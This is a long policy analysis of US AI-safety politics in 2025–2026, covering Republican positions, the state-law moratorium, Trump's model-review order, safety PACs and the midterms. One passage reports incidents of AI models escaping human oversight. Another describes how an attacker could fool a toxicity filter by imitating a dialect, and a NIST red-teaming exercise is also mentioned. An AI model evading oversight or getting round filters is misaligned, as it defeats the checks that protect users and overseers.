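Sacks attacked safety advocates much more often than he attacked populists who wanted to protect jobs from AI, although most safety advocates like technology and the populists often don't. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, tried to explain this in *The Devil You Know* in autumn 2025. He wrote that the tech right had brought Trump expertise, business connections and money but hardly any voters, so it could get its way on subjects few people cared about but had to avoid quarrels with parts of the Republican coalition that did have voters behind them.

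Leicht argued that powerful Republicans would have turned on Sacks if he had dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health as he dismissed catastrophic risk. Safety advocates were easier to attack, because "there are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators". Leicht called this an underrated cause but not the only one, and also cited old quarrels within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes and hasty political alignments.

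Leicht wanted a deal between the two sides, so he had a reason to present the hostility as tactical and therefore negotiable. Sacks may have believed what he said about regulatory capture. But Leicht's account explains why the charge of wokeness survived even though it did not fit SB 53. The charge could be useful without being accurate because its targets had no Republican friends. His account also suggests that the advocates needed allies more than better wording.

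By September 2026 Sacks had left his White House post, and the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), he replied that they should slow themselves down and not use Washington to force competitors to do the same. He was still arguing against regulatory capture, but without the charge of wokeness. One remark is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but by then the people calling for restraint included Elon Musk, who would be hard to describe as woke.

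### The June 2026 order and export controls

The administration changed its practice before its language. On 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump's post, Anthropic announced a project to use its new Mythos model to defend computer networks, having first briefed senior officials on what the model could do. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials had "productive and constructive" talks about working together. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos at about the same time. Lin's March injunction had made this legally possible but did not require any agency to use Anthropic's products.

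Trump's June order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give officials access to a model up to 30 days before the public gets it, and said it did not create a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order focused on cybersecurity and national security, which AE Studio, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others had told Republicans to think of as AI safety.

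In practice, the policy was less voluntary than the order stated. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general rather than punishing Anthropic again. According to Lawfare's analysis, the result amounted to a licensing system.

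Safety advocates had recommended export controls to keep advanced chips from China, and probably few of them expected the first dramatic use of the controls against a model to target Anthropic. The episode also resembles the informal leverage that House Judiciary staff had warned about in 2024. In November the administration was still declining to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders had little way to check whether the reviews were limited to security.

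### What Trump said that autumn

Trump himself went back and forth. In Ireland on 13 September, he blamed the latest warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", as Basu reported, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." A day later he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

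On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

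Over two months he had gone from denying the danger to admitting some danger but rejecting strict rules. In these reported remarks, he did not complain about censorship or woke AI. He objected that the worst predictions were false and that limits would help China. An advocate's promise not to police speech would not have addressed either objection.

The administration had acted on cyberattacks in June, but in September Trump dismissed the idea that AI itself might destroy humanity. So the administration drew a different distinction, between threats that officials could see demonstrated and threats that still required an argument. Advocates who relied on the language of security may have encouraged this.

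### What moved the administration?

New capabilities are the explanation that best fits the timing. Officials had heard for years that AI might become good at hacking, and they could put off a decision while that was only a forecast. Mythos showed that AI had become good at hacking, and within ten days of the public announcement the White House was discussing how to work with a company Trump had banned. The June order's focus on cybersecurity is the closest thing to an official explanation, and it is consistent with the alarm over Mythos that preceded the order.

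The incidents with AI agents probably mattered only after the June order, if at all. The New York Times article Rasley linked to about the Hugging Face attack dates from late August, two months after the order. Trump was still dismissing warnings three weeks later. The incidents may have contributed to the October task force, but he did not cite them in the remarks above.

Public opinion is a plausible cause of Trump's comment about guardrails, though no politician would readily admit to that. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and he made the comment around the time of the midterm elections. His statement against "robust regulation" later in November suggests that any such effect was weak or brief.

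The advocates' own arguments are the hardest cause to assess. The June order resembles what the advocates had asked for, and it came a month after the Humans First letter. But that letter asked for mandatory reviews, and Trump's order made them voluntary. In the statements above, neither Trump nor his officials credited any safety group. The advocates may have influenced how officials responded once alarmed, since the 2025 Action Plan had already assigned CAISI to test for cyber and weapons risks. They are less likely to have caused the alarm, because they had been making the same arguments for well over a year before Mythos appeared.

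Trump cited China more often than any other cause, usually as a reason to avoid limits on AI, but in November it briefly became a reason to accept some. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". A limit that binds both countries avoids the usual objection that restraint means losing the race, though Trump gave no details of what he had agreed to.

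Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent's principle is vaguer than Anthropic's rule against lethal autonomous warfare, but it reflects a similar worry. In February Hegseth had called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but punished the company because he would not let a supplier set the limit. Nine months later the administration was willing to discuss a similar limit with China.

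## Did Republican lawmakers and voters come to support limits on AI?

Republicans in Congress defended some limits on AI almost a year before Trump's officials began to review models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Republicans had led much of the opposition to the moratorium, arguing mostly about children, states' rights and the power of technology companies, and seldom about bioweapons or loss of control. Republican voters worry about AI too, but many of Trump's supporters also want the country to keep its lead over China, so it is hard to tell how much regulation they would accept.

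### How the moratorium worked

The original version, which the House passed in May 2025, would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the definition of AI was broad enough to include facial recognition. The ban would have covered existing and new laws on subjects such as hiring, housing and government benefits.

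Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) lists a few narrow exceptions to the ban, including laws meant to promote AI, criminal provisions, and laws that apply whether or not AI is used. A state could still have sued a company under an ordinary fraud law over what its chatbot told customers, but could not have enforced a law written for chatbots. The ban would have suspended Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination and, once California had passed it, SB 53.

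The *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* shows that the House attached the ban to money for new AI systems at the Commerce Department. The link to spending mattered because Republicans were using a special budget procedure that lets a simple majority of senators pass a bill but excludes provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget, and a ban on state laws costs the federal government almost nothing.

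This is probably why Ted Cruz's Commerce Committee chose a different method in June. It proposed withholding federal broadband subsidies from states that regulated AI, so a state could keep its laws if it gave up the money. The Markup (2025) reported that senators later cut the period to five years and limited the condition to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funds for AI infrastructure and broadband.

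The 99–1 vote exaggerates how united Republicans were. Cruz had negotiated the five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she abandoned it after Steve Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. Three other Republicans, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, had already opposed it. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them voting with every Democrat could remove the provision. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, recalled that at about one in the morning everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren’t there".

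Cruz then voted to remove his own proposal. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, voted to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. The bill then passed without the moratorium, 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, as Inside Privacy reported. The lopsided vote is good evidence that Cruz had lost but much weaker evidence of what other Republicans thought, because a senator who joined the winning side after midnight may have had no strong view about state AI laws.

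### Why conservatives opposed it

Many Republicans who opposed the moratorium said they wanted to protect children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the moratorium would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children from harms related to AI. The Texas legislature normally meets every two years, so it could not have responded quickly. Paxton wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state" and objected only to losing its protections for children. PBS reported that parents whose children had died after harm online also lobbied against the moratorium.

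States' rights were just as prominent. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, had voted for the budget bill in the House but said she would have voted no if she had known it contained the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, organized a letter from 17 Republican governors, who endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but refused to give up their power to protect citizens. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators had a more practical worry, that the moratorium would put their states' broadband grants at risk.

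Nearly all of this reflected distrust of large technology companies. Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "you just can’t let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade." After the vote, Sanders wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Blackburn had said that the compromise could let such companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk. Her list combines child safety, musicians' copyright and likeness (music is an important industry in Tennessee), and the old complaint about censorship.

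Religious conservatives also had theological objections. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors" a person could undertake. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought the central religious question was "man's place in the cosmos", because many evangelicals believe that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. A group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May were less hostile and wanted AI to accelerate, but "responsibly".

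Allen's objection is fairly close to the catastrophic-risk argument, since both concern machines that surpass people, but a believer can hold it without expecting anyone to die. It also leads to a different policy, because testing and safeguards can reduce the chance that a model helps with a weapon but can't make a blasphemous project acceptable.

Safety groups took part in the campaign. Peyton Hornberger, Steinhauser's colleague, described the opposition's concerns as "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. Yet none of the Republican officeholders Woolf quoted mentioned weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Their public statements suggest that the security argument contributed little. Some of them may have worried about catastrophe in private, and Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported in June that the prospect of a ten-year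 ban had made even people on the right nervous. But lawmakers had other arguments that were easier to use when explaining a vote to constituents.

Safety advocates had recommended citing competition with China to reach Republicans, but the argument mainly helped their opponents. Supporters of the moratorium argued that the country would fall behind if states had many different laws. The governors did not dispute the aim of staying ahead but denied that it justified the moratorium.

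### Conservatives who feared more censorship

NewsBusters' *AI Race Continues* (2025), published by the conservative Media Research Center, opposed the moratorium because it would stop states from preventing censorship. Texas and Florida had passed laws restricting how large social networks remove posts. Companies use automated systems for many of these decisions, so a ban on laws regulating such systems might have made the two states' laws unenforceable.

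The Media Research Center thought the five-year compromise was even worse, calling it a "one-way ratchet" that would nullify state laws against censorship by AI companies but keep rules, such as New York's, that encouraged companies to censor. The group exaggerated when it wrote that the Supreme Court had recently upheld the anti-censorship laws. In 2024 the court had sent the Texas and Florida cases back to lower courts without a final decision on either law. Still, conservatives who feared political bias in AI had a coherent reason to want more state regulation.

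Cruz used the same fear to argue for the opposite policy. After the compromise failed, he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader, and left-wing groups that he said hoped to "mandate woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. Newser pointed out that he didn't mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. Conservatives worried about woke AI could therefore support or oppose the moratorium, depending on whether they thought Texas or California would write the more important laws.

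Child safety also divided conservatives. Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it passed measures such as the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had co-sponsored. The Media Research Center warned that the Senate's version of that act used "safety" as a cudgel and gave companies a reason to censor, though it preferred the House version. Republicans who defended state AI laws to protect children were partly defending content rules, since child-protection laws usually affect what a platform or chatbot may show or say.

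### Preemption after the vote

Efforts to preempt state AI laws soon resumed. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force that Trump created in December 2025 had to persuade judges to strike the laws down. Only Congress could have replaced them with a national rule in one step.

In March 2026 the White House proposed a light-touch federal framework for AI. Within days, conservative groups and online child-safety advocates formed the Alliance for a Better Future, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). By autumn the alliance was also spending money to elect Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that one of the alliance's Kansas ads promoted AI and warned that Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". The alliance may have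 wanted rules for AI but distrusted Democrats to write them, in which case its support for limits would depend heavily on who was in power.

Other conservatives wanted one national rule as soon as possible. In May the pro-Trump nonprofit Building America's Future spent six figures on ads urging Congress to pass a single federal standard, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*.

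The most detailed proposal came on 4 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also require twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

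In 2025 the states would have lost their laws and received no federal protection in return. Obernolte's draft was much closer to what safety advocates had asked for, and he presented it in terms Republicans had accepted from them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that he described it as a way to protect Americans "from emerging risks" while keeping the national lead. The draft is good evidence that an influential Republican would accept binding duties on catastrophic risk.

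However, the draft's wording could make the state laws that safety advocates had kept free of provisions on bias easier to preempt than the laws about bias. SB 53 concerns how companies develop and test frontier models, so it is an obvious target for a freeze on laws about model development. A state law on how employers use software to choose workers might survive, because it concerns the use of a model.

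Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group also complained that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". In mid-September, members of Congress still had dozens of AI bills to choose from (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

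### What voters told pollsters

In a September 2026 Politico Poll, 63% of Americans surveyed said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep the lead over other countries, including China.

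A respondent who puts the chance of disaster at 2% and one who puts it at 90% could both call it a real possibility, so the 63% figure does not measure how likely people think disaster is. The trade-off is also harsh, because it combines slowing down with falling behind. Someone who favours mandatory tests, or who would accept a slowdown if China slowed too, might reject it and still support a good deal of regulation.

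Even so, the poll weakens part of the advocates' pitch. They had talked about China because Republicans cared about it, but the voters who care most about beating China seem to be among the least willing to give something up for safety. Advocates could still argue, as AE Studio did, that controllable AI wins the race, but the poll had no question about that.

Beall told Woolf in 2025 that about 70% of both Republicans and Democrats were "not excited" about AI. This is a lobbyist's summary, and it would include people with no opinion about AI as well as those who fear it. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, a Republican who blamed a data centre for a higher electricity bill would count the same as one who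 feared superintelligence.

The polls suggest that concern about AI is not confined to Democrats. They are much less useful for choosing which arguments to make to Republicans. There appears to be no sound public experiment comparing how Republicans respond to security, bias and child-safety wording.

Such an experiment would be straightforward to design but expensive to run. Researchers would show randomly chosen groups of Republicans different arguments for the same bill, for example one requiring tests of frontier models, and show a control group no argument. They would then ask everyone whether they supported the bill. Suppose about half do, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two groups at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is

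2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Testing three arguments against a control group would therefore require about 6,300 Republicans. A national poll of 1,000 adults might include 300 or 400. The researchers would also need to show some respondents the opposing argument from a real campaign, that limits on AI help China, because an argument that persuades people on its own may fail once an opponent answers it.

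Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads unless their private research supported the message. That is plausible, although campaigns also copy each other. But the ads mostly linked Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and they were meant to defeat Republicans, so they provide little evidence about how to persuade a Republican to support limits on catastrophic risk.

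### Public First Action

Public First Action made the largest attempt to give Republican politicians a reason to support AI safeguards. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the nonprofit with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The group has three political action committees (PACs). Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First supports both. The group had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

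That promise was meant to reassure Republicans, who could expect a well-funded opponent in the next primary if they supported a state AI bill. The rival network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation under one national law and had money from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said neither donation could be used to influence an election, though its chief executive and some of its researchers also gave to the PACs, according to Gage. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that suit its own interests. Republicans who had heard David Sacks accuse the company of regulatory capture may have seen the source of the money as a reason to refuse the help.

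The $15 million conservative project began in July with more than $7 million of advertising about Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley had won a six-year term in 2024 and was not on the ballot, so the ads about him rewarded his position on AI rather than helping him win a seat. Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted Stewart as saying that AI companies had spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail was an attack on innovation, and that "Republicans know better". The project also paid for polls on conservatives' attitudes to AI.

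Donalds's case shows how hard it is to infer a politician's views from such support. The rival network had also funded a PAC that backed his campaign for governor of Florida, WYSU (2026) reported. Both sides may have supported him more because he was likely to become governor than because of any position he had taken.

### The November 2026 results

Estimates of what AI-focused PACs spent on congressional races range from $72 million to $79 million. By Gage's figures, groups that wanted stronger rules, including left-leaning populist groups, spent $44.4 million, and industry groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million. About $15 million of Public First's money went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher. Bores's defeat was hardly a rejection of AI safety, since Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs'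 biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on it.

In November, most of the Republicans that Public First had backed lost, while most of its Democrats won. The table below lists the candidates Gage names for each network, but omits the many whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
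| Leading the Future (light regulation) | Won: Jared Moskowitz | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout |

Gage concludes that the safety camp's bet on Republicans who share populist worries about Big Tech "did not pay off this year", which is accurate as a description of the seats. But all five Democrats in the table won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had paid to support them. If voters had been punishing Republicans for supporting AI safeguards, the Republicans the industry supported should have done better.

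The obvious explanation is that 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026; Gage). Suppose a promise to regulate AI adds two percentage points to a Republican's result, while the national mood subtracts six from every Republican's. A candidate who makes the promise still does four points worse than usual and probably loses a close race. To detect the two-point gain, a researcher would have to compare that candidate with similar Republicans who made no such promise, but Public First backed too few Republicans in close races for a reliable comparison.

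Florida's 25th district shows why it is difficult to infer voters' views on AI policy from election results. Public First spent $857,426 to support Singer, the Republican, while the industry's network spent $259,574 on Moskowitz, the Democratic incumbent. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4% (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). If this were a vote on AI policy, it would mean that the district preferred light regulation, in a year when voters elsewhere rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

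Senator Ricketts of Nebraska was the only successful Republican in the table backed by Public First, but his success is equally poor evidence in the other direction. Public First spent about $270,000 to support him in his primary. A network of cryptocurrency PACs spent about fifty times as much, $13.5 million, against his opponent in the general election. His opponents attacked him for supporting tax breaks for Meta.

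The ads are another reason to doubt that voters were judging AI policy. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". A voter who saw only such an ad would not have known that AI money had paid for it or what the donors wanted.

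Republican primaries are better evidence of Republican opinion, since relatively few Democrats vote in them. In Alabama's second district, Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win the Republican nomination, which he did. He then lost to Shomari Figures, the Democratic incumbent, although the district had been redrawn to favour Republicans. The primary suggests at least that Republican voters would accept a candidate whom a safety group supported, but that much money might have helped him whatever the ads were about.

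## What did the strategy cost?

Critics say that safety advocates lost allies and left important work undefended when they separated catastrophic risk from bias and speech. They also say the separation split up problems that engineers have to solve together, looked like a mere change of label, and strengthened the case for racing China. The charge about allies has the least evidence, and the one about China is probably the most serious. Advocates also disagree about one of the strategy's premises, that a cause suffers when one party adopts it.

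### Allies in AI ethics and civil rights

AI ethics researchers objected to the narrow idea of safety. Silva surveyed 2,182 safety papers, found only eight mentions of race, and concluded that the field does not intend to save everyone from catastrophe. Silva acknowledged that it was "enticing to abandon" research on racial harm while anything linked to diversity programmes was under attack, but argued that researchers had to resist.

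In March 2025, a researcher at an organisation that worked with the US AISI told WIRED that many AI researchers had grown close to Republicans and their backers to keep a say in policy. The researcher hoped the others would realise that these politicians and backers "only care about power".

Neither statement describes a group withdrawing its support, and there was little support to begin with. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the division to two older complaints. One is that attention to unlikely disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. The other is that the ethics camp's recommendations are hard to put into practice. Silva blames the safety movement's intellectual roots, which on this account go back to eugenics. If that is right, the movement ignored race long before it tried to appeal to Republicans.

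The best evidence that advocates kept their allies is a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, which ARI (2026) published. Its twenty signatories include safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Common Cause and Public Citizen, which campaign on democracy and consumer protection, also signed, as did the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that promotes marriage and family life.

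The signatories asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, mandatory independent audits of advanced models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight. They said whistleblowers and children who use chatbots also deserved Congress's attention. They did not mention bias, discrimination, civil rights or speech.

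A group that cares about discrimination could still sign without conceding much, because the third request would help states keep their own anti-discrimination laws. But the best-known civil-rights and digital-rights organisations are not on the list. The American Civil Liberties Union, AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) were lobbying the Senate that same week against a clause in a different bill, according to CDT's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026). The clause, on "AI Innovation Labs", would let companies set aside financial rules while they experimented with AI.

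Their absence from the safety letter doesn't prove a rift, since they may not have been asked to sign. Common Cause worked on both subjects. Two days before the safety letter, it joined civil-rights and fair-housing groups in warning senators that the same clause could worsen discrimination in lending and housing.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, thought safety advocates had too many allies. In *The Flood*, a mid-2026 essay, he called the alliance they had joined to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws "almost impossibly broad". It included labour unions, child-safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never accept a bargain in which Congress overrode state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier models. Leicht liked the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which offered this bargain, so he had a reason to regret the alliance. But if he is right, advocates lost very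 few partners by leaving bias out of their proposals, and the breadth of the alliance limited what they could negotiate.

### Work that lost official backing

Work on bias and misinformation lost support in 2025. The British institute said it would not focus on bias, and NIST dropped fairness and the labelling of synthetic media from its research agreement. The National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research. The House Republicans who asked technology companies for records in March 2025 were also investigating the companies' past work on bias, according to AP's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025).

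A voluntary pledge to limit AI's risks to elections, which leading AI companies signed at the 2024 Munich Security Conference, also lapsed at the end of that year. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

Almost all of these changes trace back to governments and companies. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the US AISI, told WIRED that NIST's changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She was not surprised that the institute had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". WIRED could not establish whether anyone at the White House had taken part, so her claim was an informed guess, but it fits what Trump's officials were saying in public.

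Kraus names four causes of the wider retreat from AI risk: the Trump administration, competition between countries, pressure from industry, and AI's growing commercial success. Trump's election can't explain all of it, because France turned against strict European rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before he won. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million that June, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the cost of complying could kill the company.

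*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) finds an independent cause for each renaming and for each change in the titles of the international summits, but it also finds that all of these changes moved away from checking models for catastrophic risk before release. Safety advocates are unlikely to have steered governments in that direction, because catastrophic risk is their main concern.

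The administration's hostility also affected research that had little to do with bias. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. They found 139 new ways to break the systems, but NIST never published the results, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

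A milder criticism is that safety advocates made these cuts easier by saying little about them. The Center for AI Policy, for example, had told American policymakers that dropping the word "safety" would be fine. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the British renaming left people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge the institute. Safety groups with good access to ministers could have raised this.

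Objections from safety groups would probably have achieved little in Washington. In March 2025, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter affirming that AI can worsen discrimination (Tech Policy Press, *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI*). Four months later Trump signed the order against "woke AI". In Britain, where ministers valued the institute's researchers, a protest from safety groups might have had more influence.

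Silva's figures also suggest that safety research did not displace published research on ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers at the ten conferences stayed between 5% and 7%, even though safety papers increased much faster. The figures can't settle the question yet, because researchers who published in 2025 had often started their projects before the cuts.

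### A filter that fails in several ways

Shortly after Britain's announcement, Chris Sestito, the founder of the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against being "flippant" and sorting problems into a bias side and a content side, because things could "get very out of control very quickly". He gave no example in the article, but Silva's survey includes one. Several of the papers it covers found that toxicity filters, and training meant to make models less offensive, work badly for people who write in African American English.

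Suppose a filter scores each message from 0 to 1 for how harmful it seems and blocks everything above 0.7. A harmless joke scores 0.4 in standard English but 0.75 in African American English, perhaps because the people who labelled the training examples mistook the dialect for hostility. Blocking the second version is a content-moderation error, and it is also discrimination because it falls on one group of users.

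Either quick fix for the bias would create a security hole. The developer could raise the limit to 0.8, which would let the joke through, along with every truly harmful message that scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Or the developer could subtract 0.35 from the score whenever the filter detects the dialect, but then an attacker could lower a malicious request's score from 0.9 to 0.55 just by imitating the dialect.

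A better fix is to retrain the filter on examples that people have labelled more carefully, then measure its errors separately for each dialect. That measurement is ordinary fairness research. A team allowed to work only on security could still do it, but would have less reason to and might never notice the problem.

The example supports Sestito's point about engineering, but it doesn't show that laws have to combine the subjects. A law like California's SB 53 lets developers measure whatever they like. The overlap is also probably smaller for the most serious dangers, because a filter for pathogen recipes can look for technical content, which varies less with dialect than insults do. The strategy's drawbacks therefore fall mainly on testing bodies such as the British institute, whose remit affects what its staff examine.

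Sestito is one practitioner, and his company sells AI security. He also doubted that the new names would matter much, because he thought existing policy had been "largely ineffective anyway". He worried too that people would come to treat AI safety as a censorship issue, when it also covers keeping nuclear secrets out of models, for example. The advocates shared this worry, which was their main reason for separating the subjects.

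### A new name for the same agenda?

In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published three days after Britain renamed its institute, Leicht imagined a well-known head of AI safety returning to Congress as head of AI security with the same requests. Leicht wrote that people would soon ask him how "AI security" differed from "AI safety", and that his answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'".

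Leicht thought advocates had succeeded in 2023 because politicians knew they did not understand AI and were glad to have an expert explain it. Rishi Sunak, who met several prominent advocates, later founded the British institute and hosted the first summit. By 2025 politicians believed they understood AI, and an aide could find out with one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. A new name would help only if it reflected a real change in what advocates wanted. Leicht heard a lot about how to signal such a change but very little about which policies anyone would give up.

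This was an awkward demand, because advocates had almost nothing to give up on bias, which SB 1047 had already left out in 2024.

Advocates could reply that the harms in their bills had never been the problem. The Center for AI Policy explained that some people had come to think "AI safety" included ideas such as emotional harm, "a highly partisan issue". On this view, "security" restored the meaning advocates had always intended. That is a fair defence against the charge of disguise, although making it means conceding that their policies had stayed the same.

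One of Leicht's readers proposed a more substantial difference, in which safety is about the harm we might do to others and security is about the harm others might do to us. The reader thought only security would move governments. This framing changes the argument for a policy more than the policy itself. A commenter on a reply to Leicht, *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, had no interest in a new framing. The commenter wanted to prevent AI from killing people and was content to say so, even if it sounded "unsexy".

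Leicht also advised advocates to avoid state bills. He predicted that "anti-woke" opponents would search such laws for absurd provisions and blame the safety movement for them. Eight months later, David Sacks accused Anthropic of bringing in "woke AI" through Democratic states. Leicht's prediction was good, but safety groups that followed his advice would have had no part in SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

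Some critics rejected the distinction however it was worded. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators such as METR work inside AI companies, with employee-like access, to check that the companies keep their safety commitments. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) compared these evaluators to the "censorship-industrial complex", a phrase House Republicans use for groups that advise social networks on harmful content. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Byrne answered that nobody has a constitutional right to commit accounting fraud, whereas American law generally protects writing software as speech.

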